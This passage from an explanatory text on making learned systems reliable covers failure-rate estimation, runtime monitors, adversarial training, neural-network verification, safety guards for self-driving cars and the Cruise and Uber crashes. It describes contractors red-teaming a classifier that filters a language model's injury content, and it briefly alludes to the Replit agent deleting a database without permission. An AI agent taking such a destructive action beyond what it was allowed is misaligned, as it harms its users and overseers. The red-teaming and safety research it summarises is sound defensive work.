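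*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using the same kind of importance sampling as Uesato and colleagues. The researchers steer the model so that the harmful behaviour occurs more often, then reweight the answers to correct for the steering. If the steered model is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/100 of an answer.

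These forecasts depend on future queries coming from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, not their kind, and they note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. Their largest simulated deployments had 500,000 queries, while commercial models receive billions a day. The method also requires a test that detects the behaviour, so it can forecast how often a model will explain how to make a certain poison, but not how often it will give a harmful answer that nobody has thought to test for.

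### Signals that a model is out of its depth

Testing cannot cover every input, so engineers also use runtime monitors. The simplest is a confidence threshold, which raises an alarm whenever the model's top probability falls below a set value. This catches many errors like Inception-v3's on rotated objects, but it works much less well when a model gives a wrong answer a high probability, as the CIFAR-10 network did with house numbers.

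Engineers can also train several networks, say five, from different random seeds and raise an alarm when their answers differ. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ arbitrarily elsewhere. In D'Amour's experiment, the copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about twice as often on the less familiar ObjectNet pictures as on ImageNet ones.

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share, and networks share a lot of errors. Five chest X-ray models trained on data from the same two hospitals might all base their predictions on which hospital an image came from, and agree perfectly. Running five large networks also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

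Monitors can also measure how far an input lies from the training data. Comparing raw pixels is nearly useless, because shifting a photograph a few pixels changes almost every number. Engineers therefore compare the outputs of one of the network's later layers and raise an alarm if no training example is close. But that layer was trained only to help tell the network's labels apart, so a strange object can look ordinary if it has the features that separate those labels. Distance is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a car may safely pass a building unlike any in its training data and still be misled by a cue at a familiar-looking junction.

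A monitor for rare failures will produce mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate, whatever signal it uses. Suppose a model fails in 1 of 10,000 decisions, and a monitor catches 90 percent of failures but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of normal decisions. In a million decisions, it will catch 90 of the 100 failures and raise 49,995 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 556 will be real. For a car that makes ten decisions per second, a 5 percent false-alarm rate means an alarm every two seconds on average.

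### Why unusual inputs are hard to recognise

It seems more principled to train a second model, a density model, to estimate how probable each input is under the training distribution. Unfamiliar inputs should get low values, but this can fail completely. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick and colleagues trained density models on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher values to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 pictures.

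The explanation lies partly in simple statistics. Pictures in CIFAR-10 consist of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a very simple density model treats each number as an independent draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The logarithm of the density for one number x is

log density = −0.92 − x²/2

For pictures like the training data, x² averages 1, so the log density averages −1.42 per number. If another set of pictures has the same average but less variation, so that x² averages 0.25, its log density averages −1.04 per number. That is about 0.38 higher per number, or more than 1,100 higher over a whole picture. The model therefore gives the blander pictures a far higher density, even though none of them were in its training data.

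Nalisnick and colleagues showed that pictures of house numbers relate to CIFAR-10 in much this way, with similar average values and less variation. They could also raise a picture's density by reducing its contrast. In the simple model, a uniform picture made entirely of average values has the highest density, but the model would almost never generate one because nearly all possible pictures lie further from the average. A picture can therefore have high density without being typical.

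Better density models could fix particular cases, but *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method works in general. In its setting, a learner sees only familiar data and must produce a detector close to the best available one, whatever unfamiliar data arrive later. This is impossible if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, because the same input could come from either source and the training data contain no information about the unfamiliar one.

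Removing the overlap isn't always enough. Suppose all the training pictures show streets on clear days. Two detectors could both accept all of these pictures, but one might reject fog and accept snow while the other does the reverse. The training data give no reason to prefer either. Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for many common kinds of detector if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

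Detection is provably learnable under certain restrictions, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite and the learner can choose from a rich enough set of detectors. The impossibility results mean that engineers can't get a guarantee for all unfamiliar inputs from familiar data alone, and have to assume something about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like. A detector may still flag a particular unfamiliar condition, such as fog, without that guarantee.

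### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Each of these signals needs a threshold. Conformal prediction can set one with a known error rate, even if the underlying model is poor. Suppose engineers want a classifier to output a set of possible labels that contains the right one 99 percent of the time. They take 999 labelled pictures not used in training and give each a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right label.

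They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position

(999 + 1) × (1 − 0.01) = 990

For a new picture, the set includes every label whose score is no higher than this 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.97, for instance, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 3 percent.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right label only if the score falls in the last 10 places, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. This reasoning doesn't depend on the network, so the guarantee holds even for a bad one, but a bad network produces larger sets, which may contain so many labels that they are useless.

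The 1 percent is an average over all possible calibration sets and new pictures. With one set of 999, the long-run error rate will usually be between 0.5 and 1.7 percent. The errors may also cluster in one kind of picture. If 1 percent of pictures show streets at night, the method could miss the right label in every one of them and in none of the daytime pictures, and the guarantee would still hold.

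The guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change, because a picture from a new source is not equally likely to take each place in the ranking. A threshold calibrated on clear days can therefore fail in fog without warning. Engineers can recalibrate with labelled examples of fog, but they will have those only if they already know about the problem.

Like random testing, conformal prediction needs a very large number of cases to guarantee a very low error rate. With 999 calibration pictures, the lowest error rate it can guarantee is 1 in 1,000, using the highest score as the threshold. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a billion would take about a billion calibration cases.

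### Alarms for robots

For a robot or a car, engineers usually calibrate the alarm on successful runs because they have many of those and few failures. Conformal prediction then limits false alarms to, say, 1 percent of successful runs. It doesn't guarantee what share of failures the alarm will catch, which depends on how well the signal separates failures from successes.

The monitor checks the robot at every step, so engineers have to calibrate it on whole runs. If each of 300 steps had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 95 percent of successful runs would have at least one. Engineers can avoid this by recording the highest score in each of 999 successful runs and setting the alarm threshold at the 990th smallest of those scores.

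In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues used conformal thresholds for robot arms that had learned by imitation. They trained the detector only on successful runs and let the threshold vary during a task. A density model was one of the best signals they compared. It worked on a compact summary of what the robot observed, not on raw pixels, so this doesn't contradict Nalisnick's result.

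*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a small detector on both successful and failed runs of robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The detector used the models' internal activations, where signs of failure were similar enough across tasks for it to work on tasks it had not seen. It still needed examples of failed runs, which are easy to collect when a robot drops a can in a laboratory but unacceptable if they involve a car hitting a pedestrian.

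An alarm also has to come early enough. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but usually delays real ones, because the score has to climb further to reach it. A robot arm about to drop a can may need only a moment to stop. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres to stop if it brakes hard, but an alarm one second before it hits an obstacle leaves only 30 metres. In the low-visibility Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the car's own warning came too late or not at all.

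## Limiting failures with proofs and fixed rules

An alarm limits how badly a model can fail only if something acts on it in time. Engineers can also train the model on the inputs it handles worst, prove that its output stays within a certain range, or add a guard that replaces dangerous actions. Training on those inputs lowers the failure rate but doesn't guarantee anything about the failures that remain. Proofs and guards can set firm limits, but only for inputs and dangers that someone has described.

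### Training on the worst inputs

Adversarial training first alters each training example to make the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the parameters to reduce that larger loss. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with stating this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and δ for the change an adversary makes to the input x, within a set limit. For CIFAR-10 images, the usual limit is 8/255 for each color value of a pixel, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

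The training program searches for a harmful δ by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, cutting the total change back to the limit, and repeating this several times. One such step finds the worst case for a classifier that is a single weighted sum, but for a deep network the whole search may miss it. The network learns to withstand the changes that the search found, so training gives no guarantee about the others.

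Tests of robustness have the same weakness. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, measures accuracy on pictures altered by AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. One network scored 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10, but an attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10 percent. The top-ranked network on CIFAR-10 gets 73.71 percent of the altered pictures right and 93.68 percent of the unaltered ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of ten, the leader gets only 42.66 percent of the altered pictures right.

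These are large improvements, since ordinary networks get almost none of the altered pictures right, but the robust networks are less accurate on unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks. The most robust ImageNet classifier got 62.12 percent right when each number could change by up to 4/255. On unaltered pictures it got 78.80 percent right, compared with 91 percent for the best ordinary classifier.

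Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the data set and the kind of change. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The newest robust network in the comparison dates from 2024, so later ones may do better. Robust networks should lose some accuracy if, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, many of the fragile patterns they must ignore help predict the label.

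A model that is robust to one kind of change isn't necessarily robust to others. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

### An attempt to rule out one kind of harm

Adversarial training can target a harmful outcome instead of small changes to an input. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this, at Paul Christiano's suggestion, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence excerpt from a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The researchers treated every injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe. They chose this stand-in because people without special training could recognise a failure.

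The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased these examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers added the successful attacks to the training data and trained a new classifier.

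With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to get an injury past the first classifier and 26 minutes to get one past the last. Without it, they needed 20 minutes for the first and 44 for the last. The remaining failures also seemed milder, although this judgement came from one researcher who rated ten examples per classifier. In one of the worst failures, a character who had jumped to her death saw her father beside her in the afterlife, which implied that he had died too. The researchers could still produce direct injuries when they attacked their own classifiers.

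The training made failures harder to find but didn't remove them. An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. In 100,033 new excerpts, the first and last classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained injuries.

Much of the low miss rate came from a cautious threshold. The classifier blocked any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2 percent, so it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences. Readers noticed hardly any loss of quality, because the language model could write another sentence. A car that rejected a quarter of its safe steering commands would also need a sensible alternative.

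### Proving a limit for a set of inputs

A certified bound covers every input in a stated set, including those that no attack has found. The simplest way to get one is interval propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take. In a very small network, let the input x lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and let

h = ReLU(2x − 1)

y = 3h + 0.5

Then 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The whole range is positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Multiplying by 3 and adding 0.5 gives an output y between 2.9 and 4.1. The engineer has proved, without testing any inputs, that y stays below a required limit of 5 throughout this input range.

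For an image classifier, the program starts with a range of values for each pixel and checks whether the right label's score stays higher than every other label's. If it does, no change within those ranges can alter the answer.

The bounds in this example are exact, but in larger networks they are often far too wide. For example, if two units both calculate ReLU(x) and the output is the first minus the second, the output is always zero. But interval propagation treats the units as independent numbers between 0.9 and 1.1, so it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This extra width can build up over many layers until the bound is useless, even when the network's actual outputs stay within safe limits.

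Better programs bound each unit with straight lines that depend on the input. The lines for the two identical units cancel, which gives the correct answer of zero. The bounds are still loose wherever a ReLU's input z can be either negative or positive. If z can range from −1 to 1, the tightest straight line above the ReLU is (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 this upper bound is 0.5, while the true output is 0.

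The program can remove that slack by treating negative and positive z as separate cases, because the ReLU is a straight line in each. But k undecided ReLUs can produce 2^k combinations, so 30 of them can produce more than a billion. The best programs therefore split only where it helps most, and stop as soon as the bounds are tight enough to settle the question.

### How large a network can be

Researchers compare these programs in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. Each task states a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet. The tool either proves the condition, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with case splitting.

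| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small ImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Full-size ImageNet pictures | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

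The last row is less impressive than it looks because some of those 18 tasks allowed a change to only one pixel, though others allowed changes to all of them. A proof about a huge network may cover only a very small set of pictures, so the size of the input set matters as much as the size of the network.

A network's design also affects how hard it is to verify. Transformers are difficult to verify, so designers cut the number of layers and simplified other parts of the vision transformers in the competition. The resulting models had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Current language models are also transformers, and they have billions of parameters.

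Engineers can train a network to be easy to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One CIFAR-10 network in the competition classified 57.19 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 8/255 could produce a wrong answer for 35.49 percent of the pictures, and it left another 1.34 percent undecided after 1,000 seconds per picture. Even if all the undecided pictures were safe, the total would be below 37 percent, about half of the 73.71 percent that the leader on RobustBench achieves without a proof. The shortfall comes from the network, since the tool left so few pictures undecided.

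When the changes to the pictures are smaller, the proof tool itself can limit how many pictures get proofs. At a limit of 2/255, a wide network got 85.37 percent of unaltered pictures right. The tool found proofs for 60.28 percent and could not decide 14.33 percent.

The proofs also depend on the programs that produce them. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a result very close to the limit can change with the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

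### What a proof can be about

An engineer who wants a proof has to specify the inputs it covers. This is feasible for the collision-avoidance network, whose five inputs describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Ranges for these inputs define a set of real situations, and an engineer can state which advice would be wrong in all of them.

Nobody can define, in terms of pixels, the set of all pictures that show a cyclist, so proofs about camera images usually cover small changes to one picture. Such a proof doesn't show that the network's answer is right. A network could be proven to label a picture of a turtle as a rifle under all of those changes. The proof also doesn't cover the next picture, taken a moment later from a slightly different angle.

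Some researchers verify networks that estimate distance from images by adding a second network that draws the images. One benchmark in a verification competition uses a generator that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image with a vehicle at that distance. A verifier then treats the generator and the distance estimator as one network with five inputs, and tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 tasks, proving the property in 8 and finding violations in 12. The proofs apply to real distances, but only in scenes that the generator can draw.

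### Averaging over random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it works with networks of any size or design. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a source of certified bounds. The method makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawing the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It then runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label.

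If there are two labels and the classifier gives the winning one to a fraction p of all possible noisy copies, then no change shorter than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It gives the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve below which a fraction p of the curve lies.

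The proof assumes the worst possible classifier that still gives the winning label to a fraction p of the noisy copies. These copies form a cloud around the picture, and altering the picture moves the whole cloud. The copies lose the winning label fastest if the labels meet at a flat boundary perpendicular to the cloud's path. For p = 0.99, this boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Half of the cloud is past the boundary only when the centre reaches it, so with σ = 0.5 the picture can move 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, before the majority changes.

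Since each number lies between 0 and 1, a radius of 1.16 covers any change at all to a single colour value. It covers much less if the change affects the whole picture. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers of the bus photograph, it allows each to change by

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003

which is less than one grey level, or 1/255. On a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 numbers, the same radius allows about five grey levels.

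The program can't measure p exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample. By the rule of three, if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is above 0.997 with 95 percent confidence, and the radius is 1.37. Using 100,000 copies takes a hundred times the computation, but if they all agree, the radius increases by less than half, to 2.0.

More noise can also increase the radius, but only if the classifier still recognises the object. A σ of 0.5 is half the full range from black to white, so the classifier has to work with very noisy images and will usually be less accurate than one that doesn't.

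### A simple controller behind a learned one

It may be easier to prove something about a system's actions than about its network. A guard that checks actions often follows the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complicated controller, such as a learned model, proposes an action. A checker works out whether a simple, well-understood controller could still keep the system safe after that action. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over immediately.

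The proof then has to cover only the checker and the simple controller. The limit holds whatever the learned model outputs, as long as the checker receives correct information.

The difficult part is switching to the simple controller early enough. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 64 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the checker runs ten times per second and the model may accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the car can cover another 3 metres and will then need about 66 metres to stop. The simple controller therefore has to start braking when a stationary obstacle is about 69 metres away. If the checker waited until the car was 60 metres away, no controller could prevent the crash.

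This limit changes with the situation, unlike a steering lock. Some guards need much less calculation. For example, database permissions would have stopped the Replit agent.

### Calculating a safe following distance

On a road, the obstacle is often another moving car, so the checker has to rely on an assumption about what that car will do. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed formal rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. One rule gives the minimum safe distance from the car in front.

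Let the rear car travel at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate b_f. It then stops after a distance of v_f²/(2b_f).

The rear car takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it is accelerating at a rate a during that time, so it covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, which takes another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r). To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

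d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. For two cars at 30 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the terms are

15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

At that speed, 83 metres is a gap of almost three seconds. Most of it comes from the assumption that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear one. If both braked at 8 m/s², the formula would give 21 metres. The mathematics doesn't determine which braking rates to assume. Cautious assumptions leave gaps that other drivers move into, while under optimistic ones the guarantee may fail on a wet road.

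The rule also doesn't prevent every crash. If another driver cuts in a few metres ahead and brakes, the rear car may be unable to stop. Under RSS, the other driver is responsible for that crash, which helps assign blame but doesn't protect the passengers.

### Steering a learned driver towards safer plans

Some engineers use safety rules to train a model and to choose among its plans, but don't make the rules binding. In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) started with DiffusionDrive, a network that takes a few typical paths and adjusts them to the scene. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short driving plans for recorded city traffic. They counted a plan as a catastrophic failure if it scored zero, which happens when the car would cause a collision, leave the road or go in a seriously wrong direction.

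They added three penalties to the training loss, for leaving the drivable area, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. The penalty for closeness is zero beyond a set distance and grows as the gap shrinks:

penalty = max(0, d_min − d)

Here d is the distance to another road user and d_min the set distance. The three penalties put known dangers directly into the loss.

Training alone doesn't guarantee that the model avoids those dangers. When planning, DriveSafer therefore compares the model's first choice with its second and third choices, and with variations on the first that change the direction or speed by 5 percent or shift the path sideways by less than a metre. It scores each option using a map and the predicted positions of other road users, then picks the safest.

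Catastrophic failures fell from 653 to 340 in 12,146 scenes, or from about one in 19 to one in 36. Nearly all the improvement came from staying on the road. The number of plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the benchmark's score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3. This is probably because a map shows where the road is, but the system has to predict where a pedestrian will be in three seconds.

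DriveSafer makes failures less likely but doesn't limit how bad they can be, because it picks the safest of its candidates and all of them may be bad. The test used recorded traffic, in which other drivers don't react to the car. The method assumes the car knows its position with an error of less than a lane's width.

### A guard that overrules the driver

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) left a trained driving model, TransFuser v6, unchanged and placed a guard that applies fixed rules between its output and the car's controls. The model outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, one for braking or accelerating and one for steering. Four of the guard's rules set an upper limit on the first number, to deal with obstacles, speed limits, red lights and pedestrians. A fifth limits steering at high speed so that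 the tyres keep their grip.

The rules for stopping use the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the available distance:

v_stop = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

With a stop line 20 metres ahead and braking of 4 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is 12.6 metres per second. If the car is going faster, the limit on acceleration drops below zero and the car has to brake. If the model outputs an acceleration of 0.6 and the strictest rule allows at most −0.5, the guard sends the car −0.5. If the model's output breaks no rule, the guard passes it on unchanged.

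For a car in front, the guard calculates the following distance with a formula like the RSS one, but leaves out the acceleration during the response time. With the figures from the earlier example, it would require 71 metres instead of 83.

The researchers tested the guard in simulation on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in each pair contain the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones. The researchers drove each route three times.

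| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score (progress minus penalties) | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On unfamiliar routes, the guard reduced the share of failed runs from 29.3 to 18.7 percent. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 percent of routes, and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 percent. Collisions with vehicles fell from 4.7 to 3.3 percent, but this difference of about four runs in 300 could easily be chance. The researchers ran the guarded version themselves but took the results without the guard from the benchmark's public ranking, so differences between the two set-ups might account for some of the change.

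The guard can only slow the car or limit its steering, and it often did so unnecessarily. The share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 percent, and more runs timed out. On Bench2Drive, a second benchmark whose scenarios were familiar to the model, clean completions fell from 99.0 to 94.8 percent. Whether the guard is worth using depends on how often the car meets unfamiliar hazards, which are far more common in the first benchmark than on a normal drive.

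### Pairing two systems in a production car

Carmakers have begun to sell cars that combine a learned driving system with a conventional one. According to Nvidia, its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end network for the main driving, while a conventional system built on Nvidia's safety platform, Halos, runs in parallel to provide redundancy and keep the car within safe limits. The human driver still has to supervise. This is the maker's account of the design, so it is little evidence of how many of the network's errors the second system catches.

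Safety standards give engineers a reason to pair a network with a simple guard. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, assigns each hazard a level from A to D, according to how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Level D requires the most rigorous development. Engineers may divide a level D requirement between two components and develop one or both to a lower level, provided the components are sufficiently independent. Most of the evidence for safety could then come from the guard instead of the network, which nobody can verify.

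A network can also cause a crash because it isn't good enough at its task, even when the electronics have no fault. For these cases, engineers following ISO 21448 identify conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as glare on a camera, test for both known and unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach and the one for electronic faults to AI components. Makers of driverless cars who follow UL 4600 produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

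These standards mostly govern how engineers work and what arguments they must make. They don't require a certified bound on a network's output. In the United States they are also voluntary for carmakers, who certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal rules.

### When the guard has wrong information

A guard can enforce a distance of 83 metres only if it has the other car's position. In a car that drives by camera, a learned network usually supplies that position, so any weakness of image classifiers can also affect the guard. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections are safe only when perception detects the hazard correctly.

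How much a guard reduces failures depends heavily on whether its errors are independent of the driving model's. If the model and a guard with a separate sensor each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their errors are independent, they will both miss about one pedestrian in a million. If the guard instead relies on the model's list of detected objects, it misses the same pedestrians as the model, and the rate stays at one in 1,000.

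The guard for TransFuser v6 falls between these cases. It takes detected objects, planned paths and a map of the scene from the driving network, but it also uses radar to find solid objects of any kind. In one test, the model accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the radar detected the wall. Radar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, so the rule for red lights has no radar backup.

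Fixed rules also work only when engineers can express the danger as something to measure or check, such as distance, speed, or permission to delete a database. Nobody has a formula for detecting an injury in a story or malicious advice, so Ziegler and colleagues had to use a learned classifier as their filter. A learned filter can fail in as many unexpected ways as the model it checks.

### When stopping is the wrong response

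The Simplex design assumes that the simple controller always has a safe action available. For a car, engineers usually choose braking, but a sudden stop can cause a crash. If a guard brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, a human driver following at much less than 83 metres could hit the car from behind. In one simulated test, the learned model drove into the oncoming lane and the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision, but on a real road the stopped car would still be in danger.

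The best-known failure of a fallback manoeuvre happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began the planned response of pulling over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 6 metres before stopping. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues cite the crash as an example of how one mishandled event can stall a whole programme.

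Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another collision. Here the rule did serious harm because the software no longer detected the person under the car. The car would not have dragged her if a rule had always kept it in place, but that rule could leave passengers stranded on a level crossing.

Christiano's formal model also assumes that a safe way of acting always exists. An engineer designing a guard has to find a safe action in advance for every situation in which the guard may take over, and make sure the guard can distinguish those situations.

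## Whether systems built from separate parts fail less badly

A guard adds one hand-written part to a learned system. Engineers who favour modular systems go further and divide the whole task into parts they can test separately. Some argue that this enormously reduces the testing a safe system needs. Their mathematical argument depends on how often the parts fail at the same time.

### How separate checks could save testing

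Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) set out the argument as it applies to self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Both worked for Mobileye, which Shashua co-founded, so they had a commercial interest in the answer. However, anyone can check the mathematics, and the doubtful steps are the assumptions about traffic and sensors.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua begin with a system that engineers can test only as a whole. Showing that its failure rate is below e takes on the order of 1/e tests. By the rule of three, a rate of one in a billion requires three billion decisions without a failure. They argue that an end-to-end system can't avoid needing this many tests.

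In a modular system, engineers can split a failure into events that must all happen at once. Suppose the car hits another vehicle only if the vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead, and the detector misses it. Then

P(crash) = P(dangerous position) × P(miss, given a dangerous position)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than vehicles in general. They reason that a dangerous vehicle is close and so easier to see, and that unusual vehicles are more likely to be at the side of the road than directly ahead. Engineers can then use the miss rate for all vehicles, which they have plenty of data to measure. If the detector misses 1 vehicle in 10,000, and a vehicle is in a dangerous position 1 percent of the time, the crash probability is at most 1 in a million.

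Adding more checks lowers the bound further. If three independent checks each fail once in 1,000, they all fail together with probability

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or once in a billion. About 3,000 flawless tests are enough to show that one check fails less than once in 1,000. For 95 percent confidence in all three at once, engineers need about 4,100, and they can use the same inputs for each check.

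The checks don't have to be exactly independent. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow the failure of earlier checks to make the next failure up to c times as likely. For T checks with failure rates p_1 to p_T, the bound becomes

P(all fail) ≤ c^T × p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T

In their example, three checks each fail about once in a million and c is 1.1, so the joint failure rate is about 1.3 × 10^−18.

This covers one kind of accident. For the whole car, they add the bounds for every kind of accident that some part is meant to prevent, double the sum, and then add the probability of a failure, such as a burst tyre, when all the parts have worked. They assume this last probability is close to zero.

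Redundancy lowers the failure rate, but a modular system may not have any. Modular systems usually run perception, prediction and planning in sequence, and an error in any one part can spoil the decision. If each of the three parts fails independently once in 1,000 times, the whole system fails about three times in 1,000. Engineers can also add redundancy to an end-to-end network by putting an independent check behind it, as Nvidia says it has done in the Mercedes. The chance that both the network and the check fail is then the product of their separate failure rates.

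### When the checks fail together

Suppose a system has three checks that each fail once in 1,000 decisions. If they failed independently, all three would fail together once in a billion decisions. But if half of each check's failures come from a shared cause, such as a snowstorm that defeats all three, they fail together at least once in 2,000 decisions, or at least 500,000 times as often. If only 1 percent of the failures have a shared cause, all three still fail together at least once in 100,000 decisions.

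Engineers can detect a common cause of failure as frequent as the storm by testing all three checks together, since about 6,000 tests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one joint failure. But n tests without a joint failure show only that the joint rate is below 3/n, the same limit as for an end-to-end system. Any lower estimate depends on assuming that the checks fail independently. To support that assumption, engineers need a physical reason for the checks to fail separately, such as that radar works in the dark and a camera doesn't.

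Using different designers doesn't guarantee independent failures either. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million inputs. Most were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

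The experiment shows that multiplying two programs' failure rates can badly underestimate how often they fail together. A second check can still help, because the two programs may fail together less often than either fails alone. Separately trained neural networks can also fail together, as they did when the altered digits fooled them.

### When hand-written rules fail

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car had radar, lidar and cameras, and its software had separate steps for detecting objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. She was then roughly 100 metres away. The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour and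 could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 m/s², the most Uber's system allowed.

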